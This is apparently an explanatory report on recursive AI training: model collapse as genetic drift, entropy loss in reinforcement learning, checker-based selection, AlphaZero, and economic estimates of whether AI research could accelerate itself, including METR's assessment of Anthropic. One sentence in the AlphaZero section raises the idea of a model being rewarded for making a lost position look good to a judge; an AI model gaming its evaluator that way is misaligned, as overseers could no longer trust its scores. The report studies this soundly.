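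Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the average of the curve they came from, so each fitted curve is on average a little narrower than the last. The expected variance falls by 1% a round, to about 0.37 after 100 rounds.

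Genetic drift removes variance at the same rate in a herd with an effective population size (Ne) of 50, since 1/(2Ne) is then 1%. The centre of the bell curve also shifts at random. If many people ran the program separately, the centres of their curves would have a variance of 0.63 after 100 rounds, exactly the amount of variance the average curve had lost. Isolated herds diverge genetically in a similar way.

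A standard correction, dividing the squared deviations by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance at 1 in every round, but every run still eventually collapses. The variance of a typical run falls to 0.36 after 100 rounds and 0.00004 after 1,000, while a few runs with enormous variances keep the average up. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance goes to zero with either divisor, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to the sample size. With a million samples per round, a typical run would need about 700,000 rounds to lose half its variance.

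Rare items disappear much sooner. Suppose each model learns only how often each word occurs, then generates a text as long as the one it learned from. A word missing from one round's text never returns, because the next model gives it a probability of zero. The formula that Suresh and colleagues derived gives these chances of survival:

| Times the word appears in the original text | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
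|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes this kind of decay in real generative models. In early model collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies far less.

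Researchers tested a small language model from Meta, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. Each model generated a continuation of every block of the original text, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. With each generation, the models produced more of the text that the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, the second model referred to a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

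Besides drift, the text narrowed because the researchers had each model search for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. A model may also be unable to represent the data fully, or may learn it imperfectly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far such errors move real networks away from pure drift. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, much as mutation would, and collapsed more slowly than expected from drift alone. A network that drew handwritten digits favoured its most common shapes and collapsed faster. It began with thirty kinds of digit, counting different stroke thicknesses separately, and drew only one kind after fifteen generations.

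### What keeps variation in the loop

In the experiments that produced collapse, each model's output mostly or entirely replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose from model to model when new output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added. For pictures of faces, adding the output only slowed the damage, and later models' pictures lost details such as glasses.

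The researchers explained the difference with a simple model that fits straight lines to data. If the first fit has an error of 1 unit, the errors add up roughly as follows.

| Training data in round n | Error added in round n | Total after 100 rounds | Ceiling on total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 100 | none |
| The latest model's output, n times as much | 1/n | 5.2 | none |
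| The original data and every model's output so far | 1/n² | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Accumulation works because each model's output makes up a smaller share of the pool than the previous model's did. The original data stays in the pool, although its share also shrinks towards zero.

Accumulation takes more and more computation, since every model must train on more data than the one before. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on fixed-size samples of the growing pool still degrade, but slowly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) suggests generating more data each round instead. By the drift formula, a loop that starts with 100 samples and doubles them every round would keep 98% of its diversity forever, but it would need about 105 million samples by round 21.

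A steady supply of real data may preserve diversity with fewer resources. In Gilestro's simplest model, real examples act like migrants joining a herd, and their number matters more than their share of the training data. If m real examples arrive each round alongside a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One real example per round preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, whether there are a thousand generated examples or a billion.

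Overall diversity is easier to preserve than rare facts, however. A fact that appears in one real example in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 10,000 new ones. The number of real examples a loop needs therefore depends on the rarest knowledge its owners want to keep.

Some researchers set a stricter standard for avoiding collapse. The paper on introspection by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cites a finding that even a tiny share of generated data can cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets stop bringing the model closer to what real data would achieve. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for errors that keep growing. A training loop can keep its errors from growing and still reach the point where larger training sets stop helping.

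Gilestro also averaged the weights of separately trained models, as a counterpart to crossing two herds. Merging three small specialists this way produced a model that scored 65% across their tasks, compared with 59% for the best specialist alone. But over six generations, lineages that had to merge with one another every generation fell from 65% accuracy to 27%, while those that never merged finished at about 80%. The models had often learned incompatible ways of answering the same kind of question, but changing when these conflicts arose did not change when accuracy collapsed, so the cause remains unclear.

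### Reinforcement learning and entropy

Training on unfiltered output is drift without selection, and reinforcement learning adds selection. A model tries many problems, a checker marks its attempts, and training raises the probability of the choices that led to correct answers. This is closer to the gene-pool argument, because the same training that improves the model's scores also makes its output less varied.

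A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability p. Policy entropy, H, measures how widely these probabilities are spread. For a single choice it is −Σ p ln p, and researchers average it over many choices. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. The effective number of options is exp(H), which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

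In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy, H, and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The score on test problems, R, closely followed the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b. The constants a and b varied with the model and its training data, but were the same for the three reinforcement-learning algorithms the researchers compared.

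Under this formula, the score rises by the same amount each time the effective number of options falls by one. When H reaches zero, only one option is left and the score stops at b − a. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps to predict scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point.

They also worked out why entropy falls. Rewarding a choice that is already likely reduces entropy, while rewarding a rare one increases it. Suppose there are two options and the correct one has a probability of 10%. Raising that probability to 50% increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69, and raising it further to 99% cuts entropy to 0.06. When a favoured variant of a gene spreads, the variance from that gene rises and falls in the same way. The models in these experiments already tended to favour the better choices, so their entropy mostly fell.

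A close fit does not prove that lost entropy causes the plateau, because two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often follow a simple formula even if neither causes the other. Changing the entropy directly gives better evidence. Cui and colleagues restricted the updates that reduced entropy most. The average score of their largest model rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, according to verl's *Recipe*, a guide for a training library. Rewarding the model for higher entropy had not helped, so variety was useful only when it included promising alternatives.

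The predicted ceiling therefore applies to a particular way of training, and Cui and colleagues say that it is not intrinsic to reinforcement learning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the loss of entropy depends on how far each update is allowed to change the model, how much the training reuses older samples, and how varied the problems are. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) disputes an assumption behind Cui and colleagues' estimates of changes in entropy.

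### New abilities or sharper old ones

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers a model could already give, the original model limits how much the training can improve it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, one base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

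Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 0.5 problems on average and the trained model solves 4.8. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model still solves only six.

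Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning. Lucky guesses might explain part of the base models' success. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six questions they could judge, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once.

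ProRL, a 2025 project at the chipmaker Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. Its researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to keep its entropy from collapsing. They reported progress even on problems that the base model failed on every attempt. In 2026 *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also argued that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do, in this case using a curriculum, which typically moves from easier problems to harder ones.

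The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it would find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it finds the solution 35% of the time. One could call this sharpening, because the model already got each step right some of the time, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before.

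It is still an empirical question whether training can teach steps that the base model would never take in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found little sign of this in the models they tested, which were small by present standards. They did not claim that reinforcement learning could never teach such steps, and suggested that longer training and more interaction with an environment might make it possible.

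### Generating and checking

Selection can improve a model only if the checker tells good answers from bad ones better than the model does when it writes them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI companies use this gap. A model generates many mathematics problems with solutions, and only those that pass a check go into the training data for later models.

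Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and a checker accepts 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then right, so a new model trained on them could answer correctly about 50% of the time. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, so a checker that accepts both equally often produces no improvement.

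The ratio can fall as the model learns. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 16% are wrong but plausible, and 64% are obviously wrong. If the checker rejects only the obvious mistakes, then after one round of filtering and training, 56% of the answers are right and 44% are plausible mistakes. From then on the checker gives every answer the same passing score, so selection can't improve the model any further, even though its answers still vary.

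A model that marks its own work is especially prone to this, because the blind spots that caused its mistakes may also keep it from noticing them. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models criticised and revised their own text for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Adding one outside check in the third round raised it again. Chen and colleagues also report that a reliable check does not guarantee stability. In one series of programming experiments, accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the rewards came from testing the code.

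### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear case of a model that trained on its own output and far surpassed its starting point. It began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. "Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm" reports that it outperformed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training.

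Each round of its training had three parts:

1. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning.
2. A search program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice.
3. Training adjusted the network to match the moves the search had preferred and to predict who actually won.

AlphaZero trained its network to match the moves chosen by a search, and the improved network then guided a better search. The search looked ahead before choosing, so its moves were stronger than the network's own first choices. Training on those first choices alone would have given the network nothing better to learn from. The rules of the game decided each result, so the network could not be rewarded for making a lost position look good to a judge. AlphaZero also added random noise to its choice of moves, so it kept trying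 unlikely ones, much as mutation keeps supplying new gene variants.

AlphaZero needed no outside games because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. Training used a lot of computation to work out what those rules implied. Perfect play is the limit, but AlphaZero started from random play and had so much room to improve that it could surpass every human player before reaching that limit.

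Researchers have tried to do the same with language models. In a system called R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both improve without any problems written by people. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training works well where a program can check the answers. Its usual weakness is the supply of problems. The copy that sets them tends to settle on a narrow range that earns rewards, so the training needs varied problems as well as varied answers.

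### Where the comparison with genetics is exact

Four conditions must hold for the drift formula to describe a training loop exactly: each model learns only from the previous one's output, the sample size stays the same, the model reproduces the frequencies in that sample, and nothing favours better outputs. Accumulating data breaks the first condition, and growing samples break the second. Language models break the third because they give every possible text some probability. A proof that a model almost never writes can therefore still appear, unlike a gene variant that no animal carries any more.

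The most important condition to break is the fourth, and a checker breaks it. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts. A million samples would then contain about one correct proof, and a model trained on all of them would learn it as one text among a million, if at all. A proof checker could pick out the correct proof so that the next model trains only on that one.

Many tasks have no such checker, including choosing what to research. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals that expert reviewers had already rated. The models were consistently too optimistic. A loop that relied on their judgement could pick the wrong ideas even if it had plenty to choose from.

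## Whether AI research yields enough to sustain itself

A self-improving system with plenty of varied ideas and a reliable way to check them can still slow down because each improvement takes more research than the last. Economists therefore compare how fast AI adds to the supply of research with how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. With AI systems doing all the research and no people or computers added, progress would accelerate only if the supply of research grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

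### The idea-production equation

Applied to AI, Charles Jones's model of research is dA/dt = cL^λA^(1−β), where A is the efficiency of AI software and L is research effort. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, doubling L makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The percentage growth rate of A is cL^λ/A^β, so if β is 0.5 and L stays constant, that rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

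The percentage growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then supports λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the research returns, r. Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, meaning all research done so far, but cumulative and current effort double equally often when effort grows exponentially.

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if p is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

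Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research returns r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 32-fold | Time to grow 1,024-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 years | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 years | 24.6 years | never |
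| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

With r at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. Efficiency still rises roughly with the fourth power of time, so it eventually passes any level. It grows 32-fold in a little over seven years, which would be extraordinary in most industries.

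The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how sharply it does. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when λ is 1, and 0.84 times as long when λ is 0.5.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They divided the growth rates of various technologies by the research effort behind them. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that steady growth has required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

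This shows that β is above zero, but does not rule out an explosion. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 20 times over four decades, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. So r for chips was about 5, far above 1. Chip progress still did not explode, because the researchers were people and denser chips did not produce more of them. An industry's research productivity can therefore fall steeply while r remains high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, if its products could do the research.

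### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same method to AI, comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, they use OpenAI's finding that the best algorithms of 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power that those of 2012 did, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers had doubled every 18 months over the same period, r would be 18/15, or 1.2. After considering several areas of machine learning and computer science, Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

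The answer depends heavily on the growth rates used. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of annual efficiency gains for AI software. They also cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year in the mid-2020s, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives r.

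| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All stages, a higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

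Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so their r is 1, the borderline value. The other combinations give values from 0.4 to 3.3. The calculation also assumes that efficiency has grown at a steady rate, because otherwise the ratio of the two growth rates does not equal λ/β.

Estimates of r may contain errors in both directions. Efficiency measures leave out some real progress, and counting it would raise r. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model for conversation. That improvement is hard to express as a saving in computing power.

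However, Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers, who also had rapidly growing computing power for experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If the extra experiments produced part of the progress, this measure overstates the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower for AI systems working on a fixed stock of computers.

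Cunningham and colleagues try to correct for this by weighting each input by its share of research spending. The share spent on running AI systems as researchers is unknown and may now matter. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose AI researchers averaged a tenth of spending over a year in which their use grew 100-fold and every other input tripled. Total effort would then have grown 4.3-fold instead of threefold, and if efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.76 instead of 1.

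### How strong the loop is now

The threshold of r = 1 applies once AI does all the research. At present people still do much of it, so a gain in efficiency adds less to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities:

1. the research returns, r
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient

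Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In past data, doubling the computing power used for training has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and the calculation assumes that doubling efficiency does the same. If r is 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

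They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56.

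That survey probably exaggerates the effect. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and METR (2026) notes that both reports advise great caution about self-reported gains. If the productivity gains are smaller, the self-improvement loop is much weaker.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 is self-sustaining) | How many times stronger it would have to be |
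|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is close to the lowest row of the table. The fourfold figure also gives a shortfall of about fivefold if AI speeds up only human labour and labour accounts for a third of research effort. Naam's disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers.

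Naam also cites evidence on how much AI systems can do alone. In OpenAI's internal data for January to July 2026, its models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without human help. For tasks of roughly 15 minutes, their success rate was 80%. On METR's coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed three-hour tasks at that same rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the task length OpenAI measured internally grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

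These figures are good evidence that AI was not close to running a laboratory by itself, but they are little help in estimating r. The loop could also still strengthen rapidly later, because the last tasks to be automated add the most speed. If AI does its share of a laboratory's work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, so an average over the past two years may understate the strength of the loop today.

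METR has tried to measure this more directly by comparing what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test case, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a late version of the program. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was cheaper than people only for budgets below $3,300 at most.

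Stronger models have appeared since, so the result is a lower bound on what AI can do. The contest could also help researchers estimate r, but only if they knew how the number of hours needed for a 1% gain changed between the first step and the last. The average was 16 hours, but the number could have stayed constant or risen steeply.

### Feedback through chips and money

Progress outside software may help sustain acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

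A simple case shows how automating as little as 5% of chip research could matter. Suppose software has research returns of 0.8 and chips have returns of 5, with λ equal to 1 in both fields, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Growth then accelerates if the returns in each field, weighted by the share of its research that AI does, add up to more than 1. Automating all software research contributes only 0.8, but also automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05.

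Similarly, in the economic loop, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more computers and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.5 are self-sustaining together, although neither would be alone.

The combined loop is slower than a pure software loop because companies need years to build chip factories and power stations. Ord shows that a singularity requires the time per loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, and nobody has explained how factory construction could speed up that much. A loop that includes chips could still keep progress accelerating long after software alone would have slowed.

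### The sceptics

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown exponentially, yet he judged progress to have been roughly linear. Yudkowsky answers that the human brain has been a protected level, meaning a part of the system that science's discoveries have not improved, so we cannot infer from the history of science what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

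Neither argument settles the value of r. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, because an exponential increase in chip density is a straight line on a graph of doublings. If effort grows exponentially and density doubles at a steady rate, r is the ratio of the two growth rates. Yudkowsky replies that AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous, which the basic equation leaves out. That would add to L and make acceleration easier, but there is no historical record from which to estimate by how much.

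Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, which is an argument about β. Discoveries do get harder to make, as the analogy suggests. But automation also adds research labour each time a discovery improves the AI systems doing the research, so the outcome depends on whether that labour grows faster than the work each new discovery requires. Neither the analogy nor the estimates of r so far settle which grows faster.

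In Interconnects, Lambert considers how research works in practice and expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to developing AI but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. He expects more repetition and waste as companies add agents and computing power to a problem, which means a low λ in the equation. He also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that intelligence becomes harder to understand the more science learns about it. This "complexity brake", as Allen called it, corresponds to a high β. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but patent counts are a weak measure of research returns because they ignore how valuable each patent was and how much technology improved.

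Lambert argues more specifically that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. An agent that improves one score could therefore do much of the measurable work without solving most of the difficult problems.

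Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could get better at optimising code and proving theorems at an accelerating rate while progressing at an ordinary rate in medicine or management. That would still be self-sustaining acceleration in AI research, although not the general explosion that Good described.

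### Computing power, data and experiments

The derivation of p assumed that more researchers always means more research effort. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the largest disagreement about a software-only explosion is probably over how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The table shows how much research effort rises as labour multiplies, if effort depends equally on labour and experiments and the computing power for experiments is fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other.

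| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (each is hard to replace) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 (each is easy to replace) | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could at most double the research effort, and the self-improvement loop would soon weaken. If it is 2, the need for experiments barely limits them.

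In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from how the mix of researchers and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with the relative prices of the two between 2014 and 2024. Their two versions of the model gave conflicting answers, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

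Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck argument by saying that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. Similarly, they argue that training a new model, which can take months, could become faster as algorithms improve.

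This works only if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest size the computers can train, they will use each efficiency gain to run larger experiments, and the number of experiments will stay about the same. The earlier table gives some evidence that scale matters, with estimated efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power, and further algorithmic improvements have no effect until someone builds more computers.

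Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, but nobody knows how many they would find.

Data could be another bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is actually progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Companies may be able to gain from filtering only once. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help write them. Other researchers have concluded that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

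Any of these bottlenecks could turn acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, and progress then depends on the other step. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a note on the economics paper, Whitfill and Cunningham of METR conclude that none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

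### A faster pace at Anthropic

Until late 2026, almost all estimates of AI's effect on AI research came from public data or from the companies themselves. Then Anthropic gave METR access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

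METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. The speed-up was larger than some forecasters had expected. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

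Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as replying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

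METR also noted that the index may exaggerate general progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees said they worked up to 12 times faster, because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Even if the twofold figure is exactly right, it is not enough to determine r. Suppose AI doubled Anthropic's research effort once and then stopped improving, while the company's other resources kept growing as before. With λ at 1, progress would at first be twice as fast, then return to its old rate as ideas became harder to find, after the company had gained r extra doublings of efficiency. The first months would look much the same whether r was 0.8 or 2. Self-sustaining acceleration also means that progress speeds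 up with people and computers held constant, but Anthropic's supply of both was still growing.

The assessment does provide evidence about the effect of more capable AI on research effort, which is the second quantity in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues and the one they found hardest to measure. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the speed of progress by roughly three quarters. That makes the smallest estimates of AI's benefit to researchers harder to believe. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

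### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A few weeks later, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. This loss measures how well a model predicts the next token before reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. The loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, for a recent model that solved important open problems in mathematics.

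*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same proportion of the loss that can still be removed. If that loss is 0.5 and each increase removes a tenth of what remains, the first lowers the loss by 0.05, the second by 0.045 and the third by about 0.04.

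The fall in loss is real progress, but AI may have had little to do with most of it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, similarly suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power at once. If so, the steep line is a delayed gain and should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

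The measurement has weaknesses. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

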